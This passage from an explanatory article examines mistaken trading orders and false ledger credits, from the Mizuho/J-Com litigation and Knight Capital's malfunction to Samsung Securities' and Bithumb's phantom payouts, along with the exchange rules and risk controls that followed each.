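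The judges were less forgiving about the failure to halt trading, which they found grossly negligent. They held that the exchange had a duty, as well as the power, to stop abnormal trading to protect investors. Its staff could reasonably wait at first for Mizuho to cancel, but by 9:33:25 they could see on their screens that Mizuho had sold three times as many shares as existed. The court allowed them a few seconds to realise what this meant and about a minute to carry out a halt, and concluded that they could have stopped trading by 9:35:00.

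Mizuho could therefore recover only its losses on shares sold after 9:35:00. The court counted 52,413 of these shares, excluding those Mizuho had bought from itself, and then cut the damages by 30% for Mizuho's own carelessness. The employee had ignored the warning and never read the system's manual. Mizuho had given no instructions about warnings, and its system did not block orders for more shares than a company had issued. Mizuho also did not require a second person to check an order that set off a warning, although the exchange had recommended this in December 2001.

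| Step in the calculation | Amount |
|---|---|
| Loss on all 142,311 shares sold to others | ¥40.74 billion |
| Loss on the 52,413 sold after 9:35:00 | ¥15.00 billion |
| With trading and clearing fees added | ¥15.02 billion |
| After the 30% deduction | ¥10.51 billion |
| With ¥200 million for lawyers' fees | ¥10.71 billion |

The award was 26% of the trading loss and left Mizuho with a net loss of about ¥30 billion, before interest and its remaining legal costs. The 9:35 cut-off reduced the damages by ¥25.7 billion, while the finding that Mizuho was 30% to blame reduced them by only another ¥4.5 billion. Between 9:33:25 and 9:35:00, Mizuho was selling about 29,000 shares a minute to others, so a cut-off one minute earlier would have raised the award by almost ¥6 billion.

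Legal commentators disputed the 9:35 cut-off. Sumida thought it poorly explained, and cites another scholar, Morita, who called it too abstract and arbitrary. The District Court had used the same time in its earlier judgment. In *ジェイコム株誤発注事件*, a seminar report on that judgment, 東城 (2010) doubted that the exchange's staff had been so careless. They had only three and a half minutes between learning of the order and 9:33:25, and were on the telephone to Mizuho two minutes later. 東城 considered it a more serious failing that the exchange had no rule for cancelling trades when its own system broke down. Both courts had left such rules to the exchange's discretion. Some seminar participants suspected that the District Court had used the cut-off to divide the loss fairly, which it could have done more openly by giving Mizuho a larger share of the blame.

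The Supreme Court rejected both sides' appeals in September 2015, making the High Court's judgment final. *The Conclusion of our lawsuit against Tokyo Stock Exchange, Inc* (Mizuho Securities, 2015) puts the brokerage's recovery at about ¥12.8 billion, including interest. This is less than the exchange paid in 2009, probably because the High Court applied a lower interest rate.

### Dentsu in 2001 and the ¥67.8 trillion error of 2014

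Brokers had made the same kind of mistake in Tokyo before. In November 2001 UBS Warburg, later renamed UBS Securities Japan, meant to sell 16 shares at ¥610,000 each in the advertising company Dentsu, which had just been listed, as J-Com had in 2005. The firm instead entered an order to sell 610,000 shares at ¥16, according to The Yomiuri Shimbun and Nihon Keizai Shimbun. The Yomiuri said the firm was believed to have lost a significant sum, but gave no figure. A month later, shortly before the close, Deutsche Securities entered an order to sell 90 million shares in the carmaker Isuzu instead of 90,000. The exchange did not process the order.

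Employees overlooked warnings on their screens in both cases. Soon after the J-Com error, a trader at Daiwa Securities overrode an alert and sold 25,000 shares in the wrong company, which cost the firm ¥500 million, according to Finextra. A warning is evidently a weak safeguard if the employee placing the order can dismiss it.

A far larger error in 2014 apparently cost nothing. A broker entered off-exchange orders for ¥67.78 trillion ($617 billion) of shares in 42 companies, according to IEEE Spectrum. For Toyota, the broker typed the value of the trade into the field for the number of shares. A trade of 306,700 shares at ¥6,399 is worth ¥1.96 billion, so the entry became 1.96 billion shares, or 57% of the company. The broker could cancel off-exchange orders at any time during market hours, and cancelled these before anyone completed them.

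The 2014 orders nominally totaled more than 1,600 times what Mizuho lost on J-Com. The J-Com order as typed was worth ¥610,000.

### Tokyo's cancellation rule

After J-Com, the dealers' association asked exchanges to reject any order for more than 30% of a company's listed shares, and to check orders above 5% with the broker. It also asked for a single trading unit for all shares, because having nine different units was contributing to errors. The Tokyo Stock Exchange introduced the order-size checks, and on 30 September 2007 it added a rule for cancelling trades. *Canceling Executed Transactions*, a guide from the exchange's parent company, Japan Exchange Group, presents cancellation as an exception to the principle that completed trades should settle.

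US exchanges decide by how far a price is from the market, but the main test in Tokyo is whether the trades can be settled. The procedure depends on how much of the company a mistaken order covers:

- If an order is for more than 5% and up to 30% of the listed shares, the exchange checks it with the broker. If it is a mistake, the exchange can stop matching it and ask the broker to cancel.
- If the broker has already traded more than 10% of the shares, the exchange halts trading and announces that it may cancel the trades. The broker generally has 60 minutes from the halt to apply for cancellation.
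- The exchange normally considers cancellation only above 20%. It asks whether the broker could borrow shares from large shareholders, buy them in the market or raise the money, and cancels only if a failure to settle is likely. It may also cancel between 10% and 20% in unusual cases, such as a takeover bid that makes shares hard to borrow.

The exchange would now reject an order for more than 4,350 shares in a company with 14,500, so Mizuho's order would never have reached the market. If it had, the first 1,822 shares Mizuho sold would have passed the 10% level for a halt, 1,450 shares. Cancellation would normally have required sales of more than 2,900 shares. The thresholds rise with a company's size, so a broker can still lose a great deal on a mistaken order in a large company without coming near them.

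When the Tokyo exchange cancels mistaken trades, it cancels every trade in the stock from the first mistaken one until trading was halted, including trades between investors who had nothing to do with the error. These investors cannot claim damages from the broker or the exchange unless there was intentional harm or gross negligence, according to Japan Exchange Group. Someone who sold shares in that period and used the proceeds to buy other shares may be unable to pay for them if the sale is cancelled. The exchange can then let that investor repeat the sale at the original price, with the broker that made the mistake as the buyer. That broker also pays a cancellation fee and may be fined or suspended from trading.

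The Tokyo exchange has also required brokers to cap the size of individual orders since 2006. In 2018 it extended their duties to cover many small orders that add up to an excessive total, according to Japan Exchange Group's order management guidelines, *注文管理に関するガイドライン* (2018). By then, automated trading had raised concerns that a malfunctioning program could harm the market.

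## What happens when trading software makes the error?

A faulty program can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone finds the cause. On 1 August 2012, a program at the US trading firm Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 45 minutes. Three more large errors followed in 2013. In a fifth case, in 2022, a Citigroup trader made the mistake and software carried it out.

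| Firm | Mistaken orders | What traded | What exchanges undid | Firm's loss | Penalties on the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Millions of share orders | 397 million shares | Trades in six stocks, if 30% or more from the opening price | Over $460 million | $12 million |
| Goldman Sachs, 2013 | About 16,000 options orders | 1.5 million contracts | Most trades, by cancelling or repricing them | About $38 million | $7 million |
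| Everbright Securities, 2013 | 23.4 billion yuan of shares | 7.27 billion yuan | Nothing | Depended on later share prices | 523 million yuan |
| HanMag Securities, 2013 | 36,100 options orders | Enough to bankrupt the firm | Nothing | 46.2 billion won | Loss of its licence |
| Citigroup, 2022 | $444 billion of shares | $1.4 billion | Nothing on Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges | $48 million | £61.6 million in Britain, €350,000 in Finland |

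### Knight Capital's unused code

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. It sent many orders through a program called SMARS, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and passed them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the document that settled its case, gives the fullest account of what went wrong.

SMARS contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares traded for a customer and stopped the function once the order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier part of the code without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

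In July 2012 Knight was preparing SMARS for a new NYSE program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused an old flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order that had once switched Power Peg on. On 27 July, Knight began installing the new code in stages on SMARS's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, so nobody noticed that the eighth server still had Power Peg and lacked the new code.

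At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders to exchanges without checking how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but SMARS did not receive that information. The 212 orders led to an average of about 19,000 trades each. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

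Knight's staff looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading. They had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Suspecting it was reasonable because it was the most recent change to the system, but removing it made the problem worse by letting orders activate Power Peg on those servers too.

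### Why most of Knight's trades stood

That afternoon the NYSE said it would cancel trades made between 9:30 and 10:15 at prices 30% or more above or below the day's opening price, according to a notice quoted in NPR's *Sharp swings in stocks renew concerns about computer trading* (2012). The SEC had approved this threshold in 2010 for events involving 20 or more stocks. Only six of the 154 stocks had trades that far from the opening price. Trades in the other stocks stood, as did the less extreme trades in those six. In Wizzard Software, the NYSE cancelled trades at $4.68 or more, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange*. That implies an opening price of $3.60, so a trade at $4.60 stood although it was 28% above the opening price.

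Most of Knight's trades were at ordinary prices, but the quantities were far too large. Its loss came to about 7% of the combined value of its unwanted positions, well below the 30% threshold. Knight might have fared better if the error had involved fewer than 20 stocks, because the threshold would then have been 10% or less. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

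Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, defended the outcome in a statement quoted in CMS's *SEC* (2012), saying that clear rules on which trades could be broken had given the market certainty.

For all the other trades, Knight had to sell the shares it had bought and buy back those it had sold. By the next day it had done so and announced a loss of $440 million, about $10 million for each minute of the malfunction, as Popper (2012) reported in the *New York Times*. The SEC later put the loss at more than $460 million. Knight said the loss had "severely impacted" its capital and that it was looking for new financing. In July 2013 its parent company combined with GETCO, another trading firm, to form KCG Holdings.

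In October 2013, the SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). It also required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

### Goldman's one-dollar options

Goldman Sachs ran a system that matched its own offers to trade options with orders from its customers. The offers were supposed to stay inside the system until a suitable customer order arrived. On 20 August 2013, a configuration error turned them into live orders and priced them all at $1, according to the SEC (2015). Goldman sent about 16,000 of these orders to options exchanges before the market opened.

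Staff noticed before the opening, stopped the system from creating more orders and began cancelling those already sent, but could not cancel them all in time. Within minutes of the opening, about 1.5 million contracts covering 150 million shares had traded. *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, SEC Actions' summary of the regulator's findings, puts Goldman's potential loss at $500 million and its actual loss at about $38 million after exchanges cancelled or repriced trades. The NYSE's two options platforms cancelled roughly 80% of the mistaken contracts traded there, according to a Reuters report reproduced in Better Markets' *Goldman losses from options glitch in tens of millions* (2013).

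Knight and Goldman faced losses of similar size, but Knight bore nearly all of its loss while Goldman bore less than a tenth. The difference led to suspicions that exchanges had favored a large bank. Themis Trading, a brokerage that criticized the handling of Goldman's trades, noted that exchanges had a joint policy on clearly erroneous trades for shares but apparently not for options.

The rules explain much of the contrast. Exchanges in both markets decide whether to cancel a trade mainly by looking at its price, and Goldman's error was in price. An option worth $5 that sells for $1 has sold for 80% less than its value, which would exceed even the 30% threshold that Knight faced. Knight mostly traded the wrong quantity, and a firm can get little help from either set of rules for that kind of error.

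The exchanges' decisions also varied more than favoritism would suggest. Some cancelled Goldman's trades and others did not, because each of the dozen options exchanges had its own rules, according to Lincoln Daily News (2014). These differences were unfair in another way, because a trader who had bought an option from Goldman and resold it on another exchange could have the purchase cancelled but not the sale. For the most extreme price errors, all the options exchanges but one adjusted the price instead of cancelling the trade, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2013) published two weeks before the error.

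The case for favoritism would be stronger with evidence that an exchange cancelled Goldman's trades while letting a smaller firm's equally mispriced trades stand, but the comparison with Knight does not show this.

### Everbright: a hedge that became an offence

None of the mistaken trades by Everbright Securities, a Chinese brokerage, were cancelled. On 16 August 2013, four days before Goldman's error, a fault in its trading system sent 23.4 billion yuan ($3.8 billion) of unintended orders to buy shares. Everbright bought 7.27 billion yuan of shares within about two minutes, and the Shanghai Composite Index rose almost 6%. Staff stopped the orders by pulling power plugs, according to Caixin's *The Day Everbright Had to Pull Power Plugs to Stop Erroneous Trading* (2013).

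The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16* explains why the exchange let the trades stand. Chinese law barred anyone from changing the result of a trade made under the exchange's rules, and each of Everbright's orders complied with those rules in price and size. Canceling the trades would also have hurt investors who had sold at the high prices. Many other investors had joined the buying, and the exchange had no precedent for deciding which trades to cancel.

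Everbright could not sell the shares immediately, because China did not let investors sell shares on the day they bought them. Large firms had two ways around this. They could exchange a basket of shares for units in an exchange-traded fund (ETF) and sell those, or sell stock-index futures, a position that gains value when the index falls. Everbright did both, selling 1.85 billion yuan of ETFs and thousands of futures contracts, according to CNNMoney (2013).

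Everbright did not announce its mistake until 2:19 p.m., more than three hours after the surge. By then it had already been hedging, and the investors who traded with it did not know, as it did, that its own faulty software had caused the surge. China's securities regulator ruled that the hedging was insider trading and confiscated the 87.2 million yuan profit, according to CNNMoney's *China Everbright fined for insider trading* (2013). The *Financial Times* put the fine at 523 million yuan ($85 million), a record and six times the profit. Four executives, including the firm's president, received lifetime bans from the industry and fines totaling 2.4 million yuan, according to FinanceAsia's *China Everbright Securities shares plunge after fine*.

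A firm's last remedy is usually to trade out of the mistaken position. Everbright's case suggests that a firm may have to disclose the mistake first, even though the price will then probably move against it. Everbright also promised not to sell the shares it had bought, which left it exposed to later changes in their price. A 1% fall in a holding of 7.27 billion yuan would cost about 73 million yuan.

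### HanMag: bankrupt in 143 seconds

HanMag Securities was a small South Korean brokerage that traded options on the KOSPI 200 share index. On 12 December 2013, the employee setting up its automated trading program entered the days remaining divided by 0 instead of by 365. The program then produced wildly wrong prices, according to Asia Economy's *'2013 Hanmaek Investment Securities Incident' Ends with Deposit Insurance Corporation Losing*. For one option, other traders were bidding 32.5 points and asking 34.55, while HanMag's program offered to sell at 0.51 or buy at 62.65.

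HanMag sent 36,100 mistaken orders, according to the *Financial Times*. Song (2014) reported in *Korea reveals derivatives safety measures* that the firm lost 46.2 billion won ($41 million) in 143 seconds, more than twice its equity capital of 20 billion won. HanMag asked the Korea Exchange to delay settlement, but the exchange refused. The next day, the exchange paid the firms on the other side of the trades from a fund that brokers had paid into.

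Most of those firms gave back their gains, but Cassia Capital, a US hedge fund, kept the about 36 billion won it had made. HanMag and later its bankruptcy trustee sued Cassia, initially for 10 billion won. South Korean law lets someone cancel a contract made by mistake. A person who was grossly negligent loses that right unless the other side knew of the mistake and exploited it. The trustee argued that Cassia had placed about 100 orders at prices where no sensible trade would happen, to profit from other people's errors.

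The courts rejected this argument, and the Supreme Court upheld their decision in April 2023. Cassia had placed many of its orders before the market opened, and traded the same way before and after the error. Cassia said the orders were part of a strategy to limit losses when prices swung suddenly. The appeal court held that an unusual price does not by itself prove that the other party knew of a mistake. The US cancellation rules are based on a different idea, that an extreme price should make both parties suspicious. The ruling also makes recovery harder when both sides use programs, because one side may have placed its orders before the other made its mistake.

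On the same day, the Supreme Court upheld the exchange's claim against HanMag for 41.1 billion won. According to Bizhankook's *46 Billion Won Loss in 143 Seconds*, the bankrupt firm had only 3.4 billion won to distribute, which left 37.7 billion won unpaid. *Korea clearing structure in question after HanMag trading error* reported soon after the error that other brokers shared the cost through their contributions to the fund, while the exchange paid nothing. HanMag's mistake lost much less money than Knight's, but the firm had so little capital that its competitors had to pay for it.

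### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the entry created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

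The trader checked one field that should have shown the order's value. For this field, the software normally multiplied the number of units by the index price, but the price feed was down, so it used −1 as the price. The field therefore showed −58 million, and the trader saw the expected number, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

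At 8:56 a.m. a window opened with 711 warnings, only the first 18 of them visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which the trader could not override. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader dismissed without having to read them. One soft block was meant to warn the trader if a basket of shares exceeded $100 million in total, but it could not calculate the total without the price feed, and a message saying so appeared at the bottom of the list. A second window then showed the value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

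The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's financial conduct regulator, gives the amount stopped at each stage:

| Stage | Amount stopped | Amount remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Order entered | | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order-entry system | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Checks on entry to the trading algorithm | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion | $26 billion |

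Citigroup sold only $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the rest at 9:10:30, partly because of the blocks and suspensions and partly because the trading algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the day. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes. Nasdaq said it would not cancel any trades on its Nordic exchanges, according to Bloomberg's *Citi’s London Trading Desk Behind European ‘Flash Crash’*.

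Citigroup lost $48 million, almost the value of the trade it had meant to make, and its British fines were larger than the loss. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million and the FCA £27.8 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. Nasdaq's Helsinki exchange fined it another €350,000, according to Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*.

### Limits on single orders and on totals

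Limits on the size and price of single orders do little to stop a program that sends many ordinary orders. Everbright's orders ranged from 100 to 996,900 shares, all within the Shanghai exchange's limits. The exchange said that to its computers, 7 billion yuan of purchases by one broker looked much like purchases of 70,000 yuan each by 100,000 of the broker's clients.

Price limits can also be looser or absent at certain times of day. Knight limited its order prices to within 9.5% of the best quoted price, but the limit did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the opening, as the 212 orders did. Goldman used much wider price checks before the opening than during the day. The daytime settings would have stopped thousands of the $1 orders.

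A program's errors are easier to see in totals. Knight had no check comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, which would have shown within seconds that 212 orders were turning into millions. The market access rule also requires brokers to limit the capital they put at risk and to reject orders that would exceed the limit. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. Senior staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

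At the time of its error, Goldman calculated its use of capital only every 30 minutes and had no automatic way to stop orders when it reached its capital limit. The SEC treated this as a separate failing that did not cause the options error. A firm can lose all its capital between such calculations, as HanMag did when it lost more than twice its capital in less than three minutes.

The most important control missing at Citigroup's London desk was also a limit on a total, a hard block on the value of a whole basket of shares. The same desk in New York had had one since 2013. The Prudential Regulation Authority concluded that such a block would have stopped the entire $444 billion order. London had a hard block of $2 billion for each company's shares, but it was too high to stop many of the orders. After the error, Citigroup cut that limit to $250 million.

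Both Knight and Citigroup had smaller accidents before their large ones. In October 2011 a Knight trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. In May 2018 Citigroup meant to buy and sell the same block of shares at an exchange's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large, and Citigroup resubmitted only part of the purchase before the closing auction ended, which cost it $2.7 million. Its supervisors and internal auditors repeatedly criticised its trading controls over the next four years.

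The market access rule is meant to prevent such neglect by requiring brokers to review their controls regularly and their chief executives to certify them every year. Knight's staff mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. The chief executive signed a certificate five months before the malfunction.

### Blocks that staff can lift, and kill switches

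Goldman's electronic circuit breakers worked as designed, shutting off its options orders when it was sending too many messages too quickly. Staff repeatedly lifted these blocks before the opening and for two minutes after it, and the SEC found that the employees responsible did not fully understand the firm's policy on when to do so. Staff could also override Citigroup's soft blocks, just as Mizuho's employee dismissed a warning in 2005.

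Monitoring by other staff did not help Citigroup either. The team that normally watched the algorithm was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about oversized orders. Another monitoring team's software filtered out most of the alerts that team should have received. That team sent an e-mail at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

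A kill switch cancels all of a firm's waiting orders at once and blocks new ones. It cannot undo trades already made, but it can stop the loss from growing while staff look for the cause. Knight's staff tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading, and Everbright's staff had to cut the power. The Korea Exchange introduced a kill switch for brokers in 2016. For derivatives, it had already added price limits that move with the market and a procedure for relief after large errors. It extended that relief to shares from 2016, as Yoon (2015) reported.

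Someone still has to know when to use the switch. Citigroup's trader realised something was wrong at 9:07, when a short position in European shares was growing rapidly instead of a long one. Finding and cancelling the mistaken order took another three and a half minutes, including several failed attempts. HanMag's entire error lasted less than two and a half minutes, so a person reacting at that speed would have used the switch too late. Only an automatic limit set in advance could have prevented most of its losses.

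## What happens when a firm credits shares or coins that do not exist?

Banks, brokers and crypto exchanges keep their own databases of what they owe each customer. An employee who types the wrong unit or amount can therefore credit a customer with shares, coins or dollars that do not exist. In 2018 the South Korean brokerage Samsung Securities credited its staff with 2.8 billion of its shares, about 30 times as many as it had issued. In 2026 Bithumb, a South Korean crypto exchange, credited customers with 620,000 bitcoin, more than 12 times as many as it held.

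A firm that keeps the ledger can delete a false credit without asking the recipient. Both firms quickly deleted more than 99% of theirs, but the rest caused trouble because recipients had already sold them.

### What deleting an entry cannot undo

When customers deposit coins with a crypto exchange, the exchange keeps the coins in its own wallets and records a balance for each customer. Trades between customers change only these balances, which makes trading fast and cheap, according to Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades*. Brokers also keep their customers' balances in internal ledgers.

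Suppose an exchange holds 100 coins for its customers, each worth $100, and mistakenly credits one customer with another 1,000. The customer sells 20 of them to other customers. The sale pushes the price down to $90 a coin, so the customer receives $1,800. The exchange can delete the other 980 at no cost. But the buyers have paid for their 20, so the exchange now owes its customers 120 coins and has only 100.

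If the $1,800 is still in the seller's account, the exchange can take it back and spend $2,000 on 20 replacement coins, for a loss of $200. If the seller has already moved the money to a bank, the exchange loses the full $2,000 unless it can persuade the seller to return the $1,800 or recover it in court. If the seller has bought a different coin, the exchange can seize it, but its price may have fallen.

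The exchange could cancel the sales instead, but this would take coins from buyers who had paid for them, and some may have resold or withdrawn theirs. A broker whose customers sold on a stock exchange cannot do this, because many of the buyers use other brokers.

### Samsung Securities' 2.8 billion shares

On 6 April 2018, Samsung Securities was due to pay a dividend to about 2,000 employees in its share-ownership plan. For each share they held, it meant to pay 1,000 won (88 cents) but gave them 1,000 shares, according to Bloomberg News' *What Are Fat Fingers and Why Don't They Go Away?*. The employees received 2.8 billion shares, worth 112.6 trillion won ($105 billion), rather than about 2.8 billion won.

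The firm took 37 minutes to stop employees from selling. By then, 16 of them had sold about 5 million shares, some after the firm had warned them not to. The share price fell by about 11%.

Samsung Securities deleted the unsold shares, but it had to deliver the 5 million that its employees had sold. It bought about half of them in the market and borrowed the rest. Unlike Mizuho with J-Com, it could find enough real shares, because the 5 million were less than 6% of the roughly 89 million in existence. South Korean share trades settle after two business days, so the sellers had not yet received any money they could withdraw.

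The error cost the firm more than 9 billion won, roughly 5% of what the sold shares had been worth before the error. Most of the loss came from covering the sales. The firm also compensated individual investors who had sold their shares that day after the price began to fall, based on the day's highest price. Regulators barred it from taking on new brokerage customers for six months.

Eight of the employees who sold received suspended prison sentences or fines for offences that included breach of trust, and the Supreme Court upheld their convictions in 2022. In a civil case in 2021, a Seoul court ordered 13 employees to pay the firm about 4.7 billion won. This was around half of the firm's loss, because the court found that its own faulty systems had contributed to it.

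### Bithumb's 620,000 bitcoin

On the evening of 6 February 2026, Bithumb was due to pay a total of 620,000 won, about $430, to the winners of a promotion. An employee entered the unit as bitcoin instead of won. The winners received an average of 2,490 bitcoin each, worth about 244 billion won ($170 million), instead of 2,490 won, according to Financial News' *60 Trillion Won Printed Out of Thin Air* (2026). The whole credit was worth 60.76 trillion won.

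The payout needed only one approval, and Bithumb's system did not block payments larger than its holdings. The bitcoin total in its app jumped from about 46,000 to more than 660,000.

Reports differ on how many people received the coins. Bithumb initially said 695, and heise online reported that each got at least 2,000 bitcoin, which would add up to at least 1.39 million, more than twice the total credited. The correct number is almost certainly 249, which also appears in Lee's *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*, an article based on data from the financial regulator and the exchanges.

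Bloomingbit's *Bithumb* gives the company's timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:00 p.m. | Bithumb credits the bitcoin |
| 7:20 p.m. | It notices the mistake |
| 7:35 p.m. | It starts blocking trades and withdrawals |
| 7:40 p.m. | It finishes blocking the affected accounts |

Bithumb therefore took about as long to notice the mistake as it then took to block the accounts. In the meantime, 86 customers sold 1,788 bitcoin, and at about 7:30 the price on Bithumb fell to 81.11 million won, roughly 15% below its earlier level. Bithumb deleted the other 618,212 bitcoin from its ledger, and on the day of the error it described this 99.7% as recovered.

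### The money from the 1,788 bitcoin

Bithumb used company assets to replace the coins that customers had sold, so that its holdings again matched what it owed. This protected the other customers but recovered nothing from the sellers. At the end of September 2025, the company itself owned only 175 bitcoin, about a tenth of what it needed. Unless its holdings had grown much since then, it had to buy most of the replacements.

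Much of what the sellers received was still in their Bithumb accounts, as won or other coins, and the exchange could take it back. By 4:30 the next morning, Bithumb was missing the equivalent of 125 bitcoin, or about 13 billion won, according to Financial News' *Bithumb mobilizes to recover mistakenly paid Bitcoin* (2026). Dozens of customers had withdrawn about 3 billion won of this to their bank accounts. Customers had apparently used the other 10 billion won to buy other coins, in some cases mixing it with money they already had.

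For these remaining sums, Bithumb needed the sellers' cooperation. Staff contacted them one by one, and by 10 March the company had recovered 99% of the 1,788 bitcoin, according to its report to parliament. Some recipients refused to pay, arguing that the mistake was the company's fault. The Block's *Bithumb turns to legal action to recover lost bitcoin* (2026) reported in April that Bithumb had asked a court to freeze assets equivalent to 7 bitcoin ($496,000) until it could get a judgment.

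### Four lawsuits

In March, Bithumb sued four customers for restitution. It has won three of the cases, and those judgments are final, according to the Korean news report *빗썸 5억원 손배소 내년 1월 속행⋯오지급 반환소송도 마지막 1심 선고* (박, 2026).

| Amount claimed | Result |
|---|---|
| About 5 million won | Bithumb won on 26 August 2026 |
| About 194 million won | Bithumb won on 27 August 2026 |
| About 14.8 million won | Bithumb won on 28 October 2026 |
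| About 430 million won | Judgment due on 19 January 2027 |

The two August judgments may be hard to collect. In both cases the court served the papers by public notice, according to 박 (2026), in *빗썸, 오지급 비트코인 반환소송 잇달아 승소⋯청구액 약 2억원*. Korean courts do this when they cannot find a defendant's address or workplace, and then treat the papers as delivered. If the defendants never knew about the cases, nobody argued that Bithumb should bear the cost of its own mistake. The largest case, with two thirds of the money, went to mediation and then to a hearing, so it may be a better test of that argument.

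The law seems to favor Bithumb there too. Lawyers interviewed in *빗썸 '비트코인 오지급' 1심 승소* (홍, 2026) expected the August results because Korean courts had already recognised the economic value of virtual assets. The recipients would also struggle to claim they thought the coins were theirs, since Bithumb had advertised prizes of 2,000 to 50,000 won.

It is less clear whether keeping the coins is a crime. In December 2021 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of someone who had received about 1.4 billion won of bitcoin by mistake and moved it to another account. The court said criminal law did not have to protect virtual assets in the same way as legal tender. A breach-of-trust charge is also harder to bring against an exchange's customers than against the Samsung employees, who had sold shares in their own employer.

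### Compensation and penalties

The sellers' trades also hurt some customers who had nothing to do with the promotion but sold their own bitcoin when the price fell. Bithumb promised to pay them 110% of the difference between the price they got and the normal price. It also offered 20,000 won to everyone who had been logged in at the time and waived trading fees for a week, according to Asia Business Daily's *Tried To Give Out 2,000 Won, Ended Up Overpaying 2,000 Bitcoins*.

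Bithumb paid about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) in compensation, nearly four times the 644 million won it was seeking in the four lawsuits. It also postponed its initial public offering until 2028.

In March 2026 the authorities fined Bithumb 36.8 billion won and suspended part of its business for six months. The penalties were for dealing with unregistered foreign exchanges and failing to check customers properly, according to Financial News' *Bithumb Faces Six-Month Partial Business Suspension for Unreported Operator Transactions* (2026), and not for the bitcoin error.

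Any penalty for the mistaken payout will come much later. The Financial Supervisory Service inspected Bithumb from 10 February to 6 March and found weaknesses in its controls. In early October the Service was still preparing its final proposal for sanctions. In September another authority, the Financial Intelligence Unit, postponed its sanctions committee's meetings, which some members expected to resume only in 2027, according to 홍 (2026), in *FIU 제재심 멈췄다…가상자산 거래소 '사업자 갱신' 해 넘기나*. The unit said it was following its normal procedure.

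### Checking the ledger every five minutes

After a Bithumb employee accidentally credited 620,000 bitcoin that did not exist, some customers worried that an insider could deliberately create a few hundred and sell them, and that they would have no way to tell. An exchange can detect this by comparing the coins in its ledger with the coins in its wallets.

The Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026) reports that three of South Korea's five main exchanges, including Bithumb, compared the coins on their books with the coins they held only once every 24 hours. The commission told all five to compare them every five minutes and to add a kill switch that stops trading automatically when the gap is large. All five now meet the five-minute standard, and Bithumb has compared its figures every two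 minutes since May, according to 임 (2026) in the news report *'비트코인 오지급' 막는다*.

Comparing customer balances with the wallets every five minutes would have exposed Bithumb's error by about 7:05 p.m., 15 minutes before staff noticed it, and an automatic kill switch could then have stopped sales. But this check can only detect a false credit after the customer has received it, and five minutes is long enough to sell coins.

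The commission's other requirements are meant to prevent mistaken credits. Exchanges must automatically block a payout if its unit or quantity differs from the plan, have another person check the entry, and require more approvals for larger payments. The unit check alone would have stopped Bithumb's payout. The commission also wants a new law to make exchanges strictly liable for customers' losses from errors in their data systems, according to the Financial Services Commission's *FSC Holds Meeting to Review Situations over Bithumb's Erroneous Payouts* (2026). Customers would then not need to prove that the exchange was careless.

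### Two larger credits that nobody spent

The largest false credits on record cost almost nothing. In April 2024 Citigroup mistakenly credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, as the *Financial Times* reported the following year. An employee using a rarely needed backup screen had not deleted the zeros that already filled the amount field. A second employee, assigned to check the payment, missed the error. A third noticed a problem with the bank's balances an hour and a half after the payment was made, and Citigroup reversed the credit several hours later. No money left the bank, and Citigroup said other controls would have stopped it from leaving.

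On 15 October 2025, Paxos, the company that issues PayPal's digital token, mistakenly created 300 trillion of the tokens, each meant to be backed by one dollar. It destroyed them a little over 20 minutes later. Paxos called it a technical error during an internal transfer. The tokens were on a public blockchain, where a transfer to a stranger is much harder to undo, but they had never left the company's own wallet.

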